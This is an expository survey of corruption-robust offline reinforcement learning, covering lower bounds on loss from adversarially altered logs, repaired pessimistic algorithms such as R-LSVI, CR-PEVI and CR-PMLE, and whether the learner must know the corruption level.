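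The constants are modest in any case. For the deepest tree that the proof allows, the stated loss is about dHε/8, before that correction.

An adversary who can also rewrite next states would not need the loops, because a single false next state can shift a regression target by almost the whole remaining return.

### Why the number of features matters

In robust statistics, the error due to corruption usually does not grow with the dimension of the problem. Zhang and colleagues contrast their bound with classic results of this kind on mean estimation and supervised learning. They attribute the difference to what they call a multi-task learning effect. The learner has to estimate SA separate mean rewards from one mixed dataset, and the adversary can use its entire corruption budget on one of these tasks, which raises that task's contamination from ε to about dε.

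Errors also count for less in supervised learning. Suppose a supervised learner predicts the reward of each pair in the example, and the attack makes it wrong by 0.5 on one of them. If the test cases come from the same distribution as the clean data, that pair makes up 1% of them and adds 0.005 to the average error. This equals ε, and would with 10 or 50 pairs too, because a pair that is easier to corrupt also has less weight in the average. A decision-maker can choose the misjudged pair every time, so it can incur the full loss from the error instead of 1% of it.

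The regression method that Zhang and colleagues assume for their algorithms has guarantees for both its average squared prediction error and its coefficients. Corruption contributes prediction error of order ε times the noise variance, with no factor of d. The guarantee for the coefficients contains ε/ξ, where ξ is the level of uniform coverage. For feature vectors of length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d, so ε/ξ is at least dε, and the guarantee depends on the dimension when the learner needs accurate values in every direction.

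The dimension d is the number of features, not the number of states. A problem with a million states and 20 features has d = 20, since records from one state also inform the estimates for others. In a table, records of one state-action pair don't inform the estimate for any other pair.

Once d reaches 1/ε, no useful worst-case guarantee is possible. In an evenly covered table with 1/ε pairs, each pair has εN records, so the adversary's whole budget is enough to rewrite everything the log contains about any one pair. dHε then equals H, the largest return an episode can give. The problem with 50 states and 4 actions from the first section reaches this point at ε = 0.5%, and a problem with 10,000 pairs reaches it at ε = 0.01%.

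### Bounds for the total size of the changes

Ye and colleagues proved a matching result in 2023 for cumulative corruption ζ, the summed gap between true and corrupted Bellman backups. For n trajectories, the unavoidable loss is

Ω( ζ / (nC) ).

The C in this formula measures coverage. For any two candidate value functions, the average squared difference over the data is at least C times the largest squared difference anywhere. In a table, the two functions that are hardest to tell apart differ only on the rarest state-action pair, so the largest valid C is that pair's share of the data at its step. Dividing by C therefore has the same effect as dividing by ν(s,a) in the earlier argument. In linear problems C is at most of order 1/d, so the loss is at least of order dζ/n, even for a learner that knows ζ.

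The proof again uses a tree and two environments, and the adversary erases the rewards of a rarely visited state-action pair. The bound has no factor of H because Ye and colleagues scale rewards so that the total reward per episode is at most 1.

With this scaling, the bound gives the same proportional loss as the first one. The rewards in the proof are at most 1/H each, so altering a fraction ε of the nH rewards gives a ζ of at most εn. The loss dζ/n is then of order dε out of a possible return of 1, the same proportion as dHε out of H. Substituting ε = ζ/(nH) into dζ/n would instead give dHε out of 1, which is too large by a factor of H because it assumes that each altered reward changes by 1.

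A fixed amount of corruption ζ does less harm as the dataset grows. With d = 100 and ζ = 1, dζ/n is 0.1 for 1,000 trajectories and 0.001 for 100,000. If ζ grows in proportion to the dataset, as it does when a fixed fraction of the data is corrupted, the loss does not shrink.

Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, proved a similar bound for learners that estimate the environment's transition probabilities directly. They assume that the learner knows the rewards, so the adversary can alter only the transitions. With T trajectories, the expected loss on some instance is at least

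Ω( C / (T · Cov) ).

Cov is the coverage coefficient. The corruption of one transition is the largest relative change the adversary makes to the probability of any next state. For each step of the episode, C limits the total corruption across the trajectories.

A relative measure can be far larger than the gap in the Bellman backup. If the adversary doubles the probability of a next state from 0.01 to 0.02, the relative change is 1. If only that 0.01 of probability has shifted, the backup of a value function between 0 and 1 changes by at most 0.01. The definition also doesn't allow the adversary to send the agent to a state that is unreachable from there in the true environment, so it excludes the example in the first section, where a fabricated impossible transition removed the true model from the confidence set.

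In linear problems Cov is of order 1/d, so the model-based loss also scales with the number of features. The upper bound in the same paper is larger by a factor of H. Ye and colleagues think the gap comes from Cov, which is no larger than order 1/H in their hard instances, so 1/Cov already includes part of the loss from a long episode. They leave a lower bound with an explicit factor of H to future work.

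| Source | Measure of corruption | Unavoidable loss, up to constants | Largest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ε, fraction of tuples altered | dHε | H |
| Ye and colleagues, 2023 | ζ, total gap in the Bellman backups | ζ/(nC), where C is coverage | 1 |
| Ye and colleagues, 2024 | C, summed relative change in transition probabilities | C/(T · Cov) | 1 |

### Does it help to keep interacting?

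An online learner chooses its own actions and sees their results. At the time of Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, the best known lower bound for corrupted online learning was Ω(Hε), without the factor d, and nobody knew whether any algorithm could reach it.

A plausible explanation for the missing d was that an online learner can retry a suspect action. In the example above, it could spend 5,000 of its 10,000 trials on the disputed pair, and 50 alterations would then move the average by 0.01 instead of 0.5. An offline learner has 100 records of the pair and cannot get more.

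The 2024 paper showed that the dimension can matter online too. For a known corruption level C and enough episodes, some instance forces every algorithm to accept an expected regret of at least

(H − 2)(d − 1)C / 64.

Regret is the total return lost over all the episodes, including those spent learning. With H = 12, d = 33 and C = 20, the bound is 100, equal to the total return of 100 perfect episodes.

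In the hard instance, the agent waits in a starting state and at each step has a 1/H chance of moving to a decision state. There it chooses among d actions. One of them, which can differ from step to step, leads to the goal with probability 3/4, and each of the others does with probability 1/4. A wrong choice therefore lowers the chance of reaching the goal by 1/2.

A rough count explains the form of the bound. The adversary can make the good action look like the others for a number of trials proportional to C. Since the learner does not know which action is good, it has to try each of the d actions about that many times, separately at each of the H steps. That makes on the order of dHC trials that lose reward.

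These results do not show that online and offline learning are equally hard. The regret bound counts mistakes made during learning, and an online learner with enough episodes can still finish with a good policy if the corruption budget is fixed. An offline learner cannot collect more data to offset the corruption. The 2024 bound also measures corruption by relative changes in transition probabilities, so it does not directly replace Ω(Hε), where ε is the fraction of data corrupted.

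### Easier and harder logs

The theorem describes an environment and an attack designed to suit each other, and most combinations are much less harmful. Suppose the 50 alterations in the example come from random logging faults. Spread over 100 pairs, they average half an alteration per pair, which moves a pair's mean reward by at most 0.005. The low-reward pair would need more than 25 alterations before its estimated mean reward exceeded the rival's. An adversary who concentrates all 50 on one pair shifts that pair's estimate about 100 times as much as the random faults do.

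The attack also requires the actions' mean rewards to be close. If the best action in a state had a mean of 0.8 and every other action had a mean of 0.25, all with 100 records each, the gap would be 0.55. Each alteration can close the gap by at most 0.01, so 50 alterations could not reverse the order, however the adversary divided them between the actions. The loss in the example occurs because the rival action's mean is exactly in the middle of the range that the adversary controls.

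A stronger guarantee is also possible when only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions. In this setting, if the data cover one good policy, the corruption term in Tran and colleagues' guarantee grows with √s, where the comparable earlier guarantee has √d. For d = 10,000 and s = 25, that is a factor of 5 instead of 100. This is consistent with the lower bound, whose proof uses a table in which every feature affects the transitions. The statistically best version of their method relies on an estimator that is too slow to compute in general.

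Real logs can also be harder than the theorem suggests, because it lets the learner choose ν and the best choice is an even spread. Someone who inherits a log has to take the coverage as it is. The quantity that matters for each pair is then ε/ν(s,a), up to a maximum of 1. For 10,000 transitions and 50 alterations:

| Pair's share of the log | Records | Corrupted share if the whole budget goes there |
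|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 500 | 10% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100%, with 40 alterations to spare |

When a tabular dataset covers state-action pairs unevenly, the worst-case loss is of order Hε/ν(s,a), where (s,a) is the rarest pair, and is capped at order H. Zhang and colleagues make the same point for linear problems. If ε exceeds ξ, the adversary can corrupt all the data along the least-covered direction, and even a robust estimator can then be arbitrarily far from the truth in that direction.

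Zhang and colleagues left open whether the factor d is also unavoidable in easier tasks, such as estimating the return of one given policy or imitating the policy that produced the log. Their theorem concerns finding a policy close to the best one overall, and the best policy may depend on pairs that the log hardly covers.

A learner can do better if it only has to match policies that use pairs with at least 20% of the log each. It can then ignore all other pairs, however high their recorded rewards. The adversary can change the average reward of each remaining pair by at most 0.025. It also cannot raise a rare pair's share from 1% to 20%, because that would take about 1,900 fabricated records.

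## How can pessimism be repaired, and how close do the algorithms come to the limit?

Corruption breaks pessimistic value iteration because a few false records can move the regression estimate a long way, and the penalty covers only sampling noise. The algorithms in this section repair the regression, the penalty, or both. When the clean data cover every direction, the best of them lose an amount proportional to the corruption ε, which the lower bounds show is unavoidable. For linear problems where the data cover only one good policy, the proven bound on the loss grows with √ε, which is a hundred times larger than ε when ε = 0.01%.

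### Robust least-squares value iteration

Zhang and colleagues keep the backward pass of pessimistic value iteration but replace its ordinary regression. Their algorithm, R-LSVI, works as follows:

1. Split the N records at random into H parts, one for each step of the episode, and set the value after the last step to zero.
2. Starting from the last step, give the features φ(s,a) and the targets r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s') from part h to a robust regression oracle, which returns a coefficient vector ŵₕ.
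3. Subtract the penalty Γₕ(s,a) from the prediction φ(s,a)ᵀŵₕ and clip the result as before.
4. Act greedily on the clipped values, then move back one step.

An oracle here is any regression method that achieves a stated accuracy on ε-contaminated data. The proofs depend only on that accuracy, so a better method from robust statistics can be substituted without changing the rest. Ordinary least squares does not qualify, because a single corrupted reward, if large enough, can shift its estimate arbitrarily far.

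Let γ be the standard deviation of the noise in the regression targets. It can be as large as σ + H, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single reward, because the value of the next state can vary by up to H. Apart from sampling errors that vanish as N grows, the oracle from the previous section guarantees a coefficient error of at most order γε/ξ under uniform coverage, and an average squared prediction error of at most order γ²ε under any coverage.

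The split prevents the regression at step h from using a value function fitted to the same records. It is mainly a device for the proof, and Zhang and colleagues say that practical versions can skip it. The separation is exact only for clean data, because an adversary who reads the whole log can choose the false records in one part after looking at the genuine records in another. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this in the proof.

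### Uniform coverage needs no penalty

If the clean data cover every direction, the oracle's estimate is accurate for every state-action pair, and R-LSVI can set Γ to zero. The suboptimality is at most 2H times the largest error in any estimated backup. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, that error is no larger than the error in the coefficients. For reward noise σ of at most H, the theorem gives a corruption term of order

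H³ε/ξ.

This term remains even with infinite data. ξ can be as large as order 1/d, which makes the term H³dε. The lower bound is of order dHε, so the term's dependence on the corruption ε and the number of features d is the best possible, but the term is larger than the lower bound by a factor of H².

One of those factors looks avoidable, because multiplying the coefficient error, (σ + H)ε/ξ, by 2H gives only a term of order H²ε/ξ. The third factor of H would be necessary if all the altered records landed in one part of the split, raising that part's corrupted share to Hε. A random split makes this very unlikely. With H = 10 and 1,000 altered records out of 100,000, each part of 10,000 records will usually contain between 80 and 120 altered ones.

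Even so, the guarantee is useful only when very few records are corrupted. Suppose H = 10 and ξ = 0.005, which is the best possible ξ for a table of 200 state-action pairs. Ignoring constants, H³ε/ξ is then below the maximum return of 10 only if ε is below 0.005%, or 5 records in 100,000.

### A penalty that allows for false records

Under single-policy coverage, ξ can be zero, which makes the guarantee for the coefficients useless. The guarantee for the average squared error still holds, but the learner needs a penalty that is valid at each state-action pair. It must compute this penalty from a log in which some of the coverage may be fake.

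Zhang and colleagues build the penalty from the matrix

Λₕ = (3/5) × [ average of φφᵀ over part h + (ε + λ)I ],

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number of order dH log(N)/N. (In the first section Λ was a sum over records, while here it is an average.) Apart from noise terms, the penalty is of order

Γₕ(s,a) = H√(dε) × √(φᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ).

The term εI handles both fabricated and deleted records. Each feature vector has length at most 1, so replacing a fraction ε of the records changes the average of φφᵀ by at most ε in any direction. If the adversary deletes records, the average falls by at most ε, and adding εI offsets the loss. Deleting the records that support a good policy therefore cannot make the penalty along its path arbitrarily large.

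Fabricated records can raise the average by at most ε. Suppose the data for a tabular problem contain no real records of some action, and the attacker uses the entire budget to add fake ones. The entry of Λ for that state-action pair is then about (3/5)(ε + ε), so √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is about 0.9/√ε. Multiplying by H√(dε) cancels the ε and leaves a penalty of order H√d. No action's value can be that large, so clipping sets this one's to zero. The 400 fabricated records from the first section would no longer mislead the learner if its ε were set to at least 0.4%.

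The rest of the proof uses the lemma from the first section, which bounds the suboptimality by twice the sum of the penalties along the comparison policy's path. The average of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) on that path is at most √(5dκ), where κ is the relative condition number. Over H steps, the corruption term is of order

H²d√(κε).

One factor of √d comes from the length of the true coefficient vector, which can reach H√d, and the other comes from averaging over d directions. The result holds against any comparison policy with finite κ.

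For this term to be below H, ε must be below 1/(H²d²κ), again ignoring constants. With 10 steps, 20 features and κ = 3, that limit is about 8 records in a million. A theorem of this kind mainly shows how the loss scales, and would rarely guarantee a useful return for a real log.

### Why the penalty contains a square root

Earlier work on corrupted online learning used a different penalty, Hε√(φᵀΛ⁻²φ). In a table it equals Hε/ν(s,a), which is the largest share of the pair's records that the adversary can corrupt, times a shift of order H in each target. The penalty of Zhang and colleagues, without its factor of √d, becomes H√(ε/ν). With ε = 1%:

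| Pair's share of the log, ν | Hε/ν | H√(ε/ν) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.04H | 0.20H |
| 4% | 0.25H | 0.50H |
| 1% | H | H |
| 0.1% | 10H | 3.2H |

The older penalty is smaller whenever ν exceeds ε. When ν is below ε, both penalties exceed H, so the value is clipped to zero either way. The square-root penalty therefore has no advantage in the tabular case.

The choice of penalty matters when state-action pairs share features. A typical record has a component of size about √m in a direction where the covariance matrix has eigenvalue m. That direction contributes about m/m² = 1/m to φᵀΛ⁻²φ, which the older penalty uses, and about m/m = 1 to φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, which the newer one uses. A single poorly covered direction, where m is small, can therefore make the older penalty very large for ordinary records, while the newer one stays bounded.

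Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of a million records, three features and ε = 1%. They compared both penalties with the largest bias that corrupting the rewards and next states could cause. With good coverage, the older penalty was only slightly larger than that bias. When they weakened coverage by shrinking one eigenvalue, the older penalty grew rapidly, although the bias stayed bounded. The newer penalty was looser under good coverage but stayed bounded as the eigenvalue shrank. Neither penalty was tight at every level of coverage, and Zhang and colleagues expect that removing the square root will require a new one.

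In the tabular setting, the older penalty already removes the gap between √ε and ε. The average of Hε/ν(s,a) along the comparison policy's path is Hε times the sum of d(s,a)/ν(s,a) over all state-action pairs, which is at most HεSAκ. Over H steps, this gives a loss of order H²SAκε under single-policy coverage alone. The gap is therefore a problem for linear function approximation, where the learner cannot treat each pair separately.

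### Weighting records by how much they reveal

In 2023, Ye and colleagues obtained a loss proportional to the cumulative corruption ζ for general function classes. They kept least squares but gave some records less weight than others.

The idea is easiest to see for a single decision. Record i contains a state-action pair zᵢ and an outcome

yᵢ = f̄(zᵢ) + ζᵢ + noise,

where f̄ is the true value function and the sizes of the corruptions ζᵢ add up to ζ. Least squares fits a function f̂. The learner then forms a confidence set from all functions whose total squared distance from f̂, summed over the data, is at most some radius squared. Let L be the logarithm of the size of the function class. On clean data a radius of order √L is enough to include f̄.

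Corruption adds the term 2Σ(f̂(zᵢ) − f̄(zᵢ))ζᵢ to the squared distance. If we know only that f̂ and f̄ differ by at most 1, this term can be as large as 2ζ, so the radius must grow to order √(ζ + L). The penalty is the radius times the uncertainty u(z), which measures how far two candidate functions can differ at z relative to how far they differ over the whole dataset. In a linear problem, u is about √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is again a sum over records. With n well-spread records, u is of order √(d/n), so the loss due to corruption is of order √(dζ/n).

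Bounding every difference by 1 is wasteful. On a pair with thousands of records, f̂ and f̄ cannot differ much without also differing a lot over the dataset. The dangerous records are the informative ones, which have few others like them and so have a large influence on the fit nearby. Ye and colleagues divide each record's squared error by

σᵢ² = max(1, u(zᵢ)/α),

where α is a constant that the learner chooses. The more uncertain the learner is at zᵢ, the less that record counts.

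Let R be the distance between f̂ and f̄ over the weighted data. By the definition of u, the difference at record i is at most about u(zᵢ)R. Dividing by σᵢ² cancels u(zᵢ) and leaves at most αR|ζᵢ|. The corruption term is therefore at most of order αζR, which gives

R² ≤ constant × (L + αζR), and so R is of order √L + αζ.

With α = √L/ζ, the radius is back to order √L, the same as on clean data.

The corruption still has a cost, because records with less weight provide less evidence and the uncertainty rises. A table shows the net effect. Suppose ζ = 100 and L = 4, so α = 0.02. Up to constants, the penalties for pairs with different numbers of records are:

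| Records of the pair | Largest shift ζ could cause | Penalty for noise only | Unweighted, radius √(ζ + L) | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2,500 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

The pair with 400 records has a weight σ² of 6.25, so its records count as 64, its uncertainty is 1/8, and its penalty is 2/8 = 0.25. In general, the weighted penalty for a pair with m records is the larger of √(L/m), which covers noise, and ζ/m, which is the most that a total corruption of ζ could move an average of m rewards. The unweighted penalty is also valid, but it is five times too large for the well-covered pair.

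In the tabular setting, all records of a state-action pair have the same weight, so weighting leaves the pair's average reward unchanged and only increases the penalty. When pairs share features, the weights also change the fit.

### Finding the weights

The definition is circular, since each weight depends on an uncertainty that depends on all the weights. An online learner can avoid this by setting each weight from earlier rounds. An offline learner has all the data at once, so Ye and colleagues compute the weights iteratively. They start with every weight at 1, compute the uncertainties, update the weights from them and repeat until no σ² more than doubles in an iteration.

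In the example, the pair with 400 records has an initial uncertainty of 0.05, so σ² becomes 0.05/0.02 = 2.5. Its records now count as 160, so the uncertainty rises to 0.079 and σ² becomes 3.95. That is less than double 2.5, so the iteration stops there, before reaching the exact solution of 6.25. Ye and colleagues prove that this is close enough, because the argument above only requires σ² to be within a factor of two of the value computed from the current uncertainty. The weights can only rise from round to round and have an upper limit, so the process always ends.

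Computing u(z) is simple in a linear problem. For a general function class, it requires finding the two candidate functions that differ most at z relative to the rest of the data, which can be very hard. UWMSG, the neural version of the method, instead estimates u from the disagreement within an ensemble.

### What CR-PEVI guarantees, and for which data

CR-PEVI, short for corruption-robust pessimistic value iteration, performs the weighted regression at each step of the backward pass and subtracts the weighted penalty. With n trajectories, total reward of at most 1 per episode and a known ζ, its loss is of order

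H√(L/(nC)) + ζ/(nC),

up to logarithmic factors. The constant C is the coverage measure from the previous section. In a linear problem with the best possible coverage it is of order 1/d, and the corruption term becomes dζ/n, which matches the lower bound. If ζ grows no faster than √n, corruption does not change the order of the loss at all.

The paper's abstract attributes this rate to single-policy coverage, but the bound with C requires a stronger condition, which Ye and colleagues call a well-explored dataset. Under this condition, any two candidate functions that differ somewhere must also differ measurably over the data. For linear functions, this amounts to uniform coverage. If a tabular dataset lacks even one state-action pair, two functions can differ on that pair alone, so C is zero and the bound is infinite.

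A more general version of the theorem holds without this condition. It replaces 1/C with a coefficient CC that measures the weighted uncertainty along the optimal policy's path, so the corruption term is ζ × CC/n. In the tabular case, the weights cancel, leaving the average of 1/ν(s,a) on the optimal path, which is at most SAκ. The tabular loss is then proportional to ζ under single-policy coverage, which agrees with the calculation for the penalty Hε/ν.

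In a linear problem, the weights need not cancel. The log might cover some direction through a few records with long feature vectors, while the optimal policy visits many state-action pairs with short ones. Down-weighting then reduces the weight of the log's records more than that of the pairs the policy visits, so CC can be large even when κ is small. Getting the rate ζ/n under single-policy coverage therefore requires checking CC, which depends on the weights and, through them, on ζ.

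The theorem is also limited to corruption during collection, whereas the guarantees for R-LSVI cover an intruder who edits a finished log.

### Estimating the transition probabilities

The methods so far estimate values. For these, the function class has to contain the Bellman backup of every function that the algorithm might produce, an assumption called completeness. A learner that estimates the transition probabilities only needs a class of models that contains the true one. In 2024, Ye and colleagues adapted uncertainty weighting to this setting with corruption-robust pessimistic maximum likelihood, or CR-PMLE. Their learner already knows the rewards. It proceeds in four steps:

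1. Use the same iteration to compute a weight for each record. The uncertainty now measures how far two models' predicted distributions of the next state can differ at that record, relative to how far they differ over the data.
2. Find the model with the highest weighted log-likelihood.
3. Keep every model whose weighted log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the highest at each step.
4. Choose the policy with the best worst-case return over the models that remain.

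The weights are harder to justify here than for least squares. In least squares, the effect of corruption on the fit is the product of the corruption and a difference between two functions, and the weight cancels the difference. The logarithm of a probability ratio does not factor into such a product. Ye and colleagues recover a product of corruption and uncertainty by using the inequality log x ≤ x − 1 and treating the next states that the adversary made more likely separately from those it made less likely.

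The argument requires that the true probability of any next state and its probability under any candidate model differ by at most a constant factor B. It also assumes, as mentioned in the previous section, that the adversary never fabricates impossible transitions. A user worried about such records would have to discard them first, which requires knowing which transitions are impossible.

With T trajectories and a corruption level of C, now measured by relative changes in the transition probabilities, the corruption term is

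CH / (T × Cov).

Cov is the uniform coverage coefficient from the previous section, and the term exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H. As with CR-PEVI, a more general bound does not require uniform coverage but contains a coefficient that depends on the weights.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to searching the whole class of models, which is feasible when the class is a short list of candidate simulators. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this type are computationally inefficient for a large class, and they leave a practical version to future work.

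### More features than records

None of these guarantees is very informative when the number of features d exceeds the number of records. Tran and colleagues handle this case when only a small, unknown set of s features matters.

R-LSVI can use a sparse regression oracle, whose estimate has at most s nonzero coefficients. This works without a penalty under uniform coverage, but under single-policy coverage the penalty is too large, as mentioned in the first section.

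The difference between the estimated and true coefficients involves at most 2s features. If the learner knew which ones, it could compute the penalty from those alone. Since it doesn't, it has to assume the worst set of 2s features for each pair separately to make the penalty valid at every pair. That set can vary from pair to pair, even though the actual error involves one fixed set.

Suppose s = 5, d = 10,000 and each feature is active in 1% of state-action pairs. A fixed set of ten features averages 0.1 active features per pair. But a typical pair has about 100 active features, so its worst set of ten contains only active ones. Using the worst set for each pair therefore makes the squared penalty about 100 times as large as using a fixed set. Tran and colleagues prove the effect for features that are active half the time, where the factor is only about two. They show that the standard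 analysis breaks down, but not that every version of value iteration must fail.

Value iteration needs its estimates to be valid at every state-action pair because it chooses its policy after making them, and that choice favors any action whose value is overestimated. An actor-critic method reverses the order, with the actor choosing a policy before the critic pessimistically estimates its value. Since the policy is already fixed, the critic only has to avoid overestimating that policy's return from the initial state.

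In the sparse version, the critic finds the coefficient vectors that give the policy the lowest initial value. At each step, these vectors must stay close to the robust regression estimate, have bounded size, and have at most s nonzero entries. The actor then shifts probability towards actions with higher estimated values by multiplying each action's probability by exp(ηQ), where η is a small step size, and normalising. After N rounds, the bound depends on s and only logarithmically on d.

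### What an efficient oracle costs

The rate under single-policy coverage depends on the regression oracle. One oracle has an average squared error of order ε, the best possible, but it has to search over sets of features, which is NP-hard in general. With this oracle, the corruption term is H³√(κsε). The other oracle runs in polynomial time, but its squared error is of order √ε, so the corruption term becomes H³√(κs) × ε^(1/4).

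When ε = 0.01%, √ε is 0.01 and ε^(1/4) is 0.1, so the efficient oracle makes the corruption term ten times larger. With this oracle, halving the loss from corruption requires reducing ε by a factor of 16.

Even with the efficient oracle, the whole algorithm is not efficient. Limiting the critic to s nonzero entries is a hard combinatorial constraint, and Tran and colleagues know of no way to solve the critic's problem in polynomial time without further assumptions about the data. Dropping the limit would bring the factor of √s back up to √d.

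Sampling error also falls slowly as the dataset grows. Tran and colleagues point out that the faster rate in earlier work leaves out a constant that grows as the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix shrinks. Their own sampling error doesn't depend on that constant, but it falls as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

Under uniform coverage, the sparse method runs in polynomial time, with a corruption term of order H³s√ε/ξ. For features whose entries are each at most 1, the paper's corresponding term for R-LSVI is √d × ε/ξ, apart from powers of H. The sparse method's term is smaller only if ε exceeds s²/d, which is 0.25% of the records when s = 5 and d = 10,000. Below that threshold, the sparse method's advantage is that its sampling error does not grow with a power of d.

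### The rates side by side

The table gives the corruption term of each guarantee, without constants and logarithmic factors. The entries are not directly comparable across papers, because returns are at most H for R-LSVI and the sparse methods but at most 1 for the other two, and the sparse methods also scale their features differently.

| Method | Coverage of the clean data | Corruption term | Must know the corruption level? | Computation |
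|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-LSVI, no penalty (Zhang and colleagues) | Uniform, ξ | H³ε/ξ | No, if the oracle does not | H robust regressions |
| R-LSVI with penalty | Single-policy, κ | H²d√(κε) | Yes, ε | H robust regressions |
| CR-PEVI (Ye and colleagues, 2023) | Well-explored, C | ζ/(nC), or dζ/n if linear | Yes, ζ | Simple weights if linear, hard in general |
| CR-PEVI, general bound | Weighted coefficient CC | ζ × CC/n | Yes, ζ | As above |
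| CR-PMLE (Ye and colleagues, 2024) | Uniform over models, Cov | CH/(T × Cov) | Yes, C | Search through the model class |
| Sparse actor-critic (Tran and colleagues) | Uniform, ξ | H³s√ε/ξ | No, if the oracle does not | Polynomial |
| Sparse actor-critic, best oracle | Sparse single-policy, κ | H³√(κsε) | Yes, ε | NP-hard regression and a hard critic problem |
| Sparse actor-critic, efficient oracle | Sparse single-policy, κ | H³√(κs) × ε^(1/4) | Yes, ε | Polynomial regression, but a hard critic problem |

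### The gaps that remain

For linear problems with uniform coverage, the dependence on d and on the amount of corruption is settled, but the dependence on H is not. R-LSVI's bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H², and one of those factors of H seems to come from a cautious treatment of the split. CR-PEVI's bound is closer when expressed in the same units. If every altered record has the largest possible gap, ζ is εnH, so dζ/n is dHε when the maximum return is 1, or dH²ε when it is H, which is one factor of H above the lower bound. The adversary in the lower bound changes only rewards. An adversary who can also falsify next states is stronger, so the lower bound may be too low here.

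The larger gap is between √ε and ε for linear problems with single-policy coverage. The square root appears when the proof converts the oracle's average squared error, which is of order ε, into an error along the comparison policy's path. This conversion is exact only if the error is about the same size everywhere the policy goes. An adversary who can corrupt only a little data can cause large errors on a few state-action pairs or small errors on many, but in tabular problems the learner loses less than √ε either way when ε is small. No lower bound shows that linear problems are worse than tabular ones.

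Recent work has not closed this gap in general. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) proves a nearly linear dependence on ε when the data cover every direction and a √ε dependence under weaker coverage. It describes the same split in earlier work on single-agent learning and two-player games. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024) reports the optimal order of ε with minimal coverage of the clean data alone, but only under extra structural assumptions.

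## Does the learner have to know how much was corrupted?

Every repaired penalty in the previous section takes the corruption level, ε or ζ, as an input, but someone who is given a log rarely knows it. Ideally, a learner would find a near-optimal policy if the log is clean, and a slightly worse one if a small part of it is corrupted, without knowing the level. Zhang and colleagues proved that no learner can do this without full coverage.

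Their theorem applies to any learner whose suboptimality on clean data shrinks to zero as the log grows whenever the comparison policy has a finite κ. For every ε up to 1/2, there is an environment and a way to corrupt a fraction ε of its log such that the learner's suboptimality is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/4. Because there is only one decision and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a suboptimality of 1/2 is half the largest possible return.

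### A bandit with one suspicious arm

The proof uses a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two actions called arms. Suppose a log has 10,000 records and ε is 0.1. Arm 1 supplies 1,000 records, all with a reward of 1. The other 9,000 come from arm 2, and their rewards average 0.5. Either the log is clean and arm 1 is excellent, or arm 1 always gives a reward of 0 and an adversary has changed all 1,000 of its zeros to ones.

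| | True mean of arm 1 | Loss from choosing arm 1 | Loss from choosing arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log is clean | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Arm 1's records are forged | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A learner whose error vanishes on clean data must choose arm 1, because the log could be clean. If the records are forged, it loses 0.5. As with the earlier lower bound, a larger log would not reduce this loss.

The theorem includes a probability because the number of records for arm 1 varies by chance. If there are more than 1,000, the adversary cannot alter them all. If the arm made up 9% of the log, it would have about 900 records and would almost never have more than the adversary can alter.

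The loss also stays at 0.5 however small ε is. With ε = 0.1% and a million records, the adversary can do the same thing using an arm with about 1,000 records. By contrast, the unavoidable loss in the earlier lower bound shrinks in proportion to ε.

A learner that assumes ε = 0.1 gives arm 1 a lower bound of 0, because all of that arm's records could be false. The adversary could instead have altered 1,000 of arm 2's 9,000 records, which would move that arm's average by 0.11, so arm 2's lower bound is about 0.39. These figures ignore sampling noise. The learner picks arm 2, which is right if arm 1's records are forged but loses 0.5 in reward if they are genuine.

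Knowing ε therefore tells the learner which policies it can safely give up on, but not which explanation is true. Arm 2 has κ = 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so a guarantee under single-policy coverage requires the learner to do nearly as well as arm 2 when ε is small. Arm 1 has κ = 10, so κε = 1 and the guarantee requires nothing relative to arm 1. A learner that knows ε can reject arm 1 without violating the guarantee, even if arm 1 is excellent.

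### Why full coverage removes the need

Suppose the two arms had 5,000 records each. An adversary who alters 1,000 rewards can change the difference between the arms' average rewards by at most 0.2. Without using ε, a learner that picks the arm with the higher average loses nothing on a clean log and at most 0.2 on a corrupted one.

The same reasoning applies to the robust value iteration of Zhang and colleagues under uniform coverage. It subtracts no penalty, so it needs neither ε nor the coverage level ξ, provided that its regression oracle does not need ε. An oracle that discards the most extreme fraction ε of the records would need it.

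The guarantee still depends on ε, even if the algorithm does not. Its corruption term is proportional to ε/ξ, and in the suspicious bandit ε and the uniform coverage level ξ are both 0.1, so the ratio is 1. The algorithm would choose arm 1 there and, if the records were forged, lose 0.5 without violating its guarantee. A user who has no idea of ε can run the algorithm but cannot tell whether the guarantee is strong enough to be useful.

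Under weaker coverage, changing the kind of algorithm does not remove the need to know ε. The actor-critic method of Tran and colleagues avoids a separate penalty for each state-action pair, but it still uses ε. It adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance matrix, and that multiple depends on ε. So does the limit on how far the critic's coefficients may lie from the regression estimate. With uniform coverage, the critic does not need this limit and instead uses the admissible coefficients closest to the estimate.

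A learner can also avoid using ε by competing with fewer policies. Suppose it ignores every arm with less than 20% of the log and picks the highest average among the rest. Corruption can change the difference between two of these averages by at most about ε/0.2, or 5ε, so the loss against well-covered arms stays proportional to ε. This does not contradict the theorem, because when the best arm is rare, the learner ignores it and its error does not vanish even on clean data. The user has to decide which arms to ignore instead of guessing ε.

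### Guessing too low or too high

In the suspicious bandit, the learner's choice depends on the assumed ε as follows:

| Assumed ε | Lower bound, arm 1 | Lower bound, arm 2 | Choice | Loss if clean | Loss if forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | Arm 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
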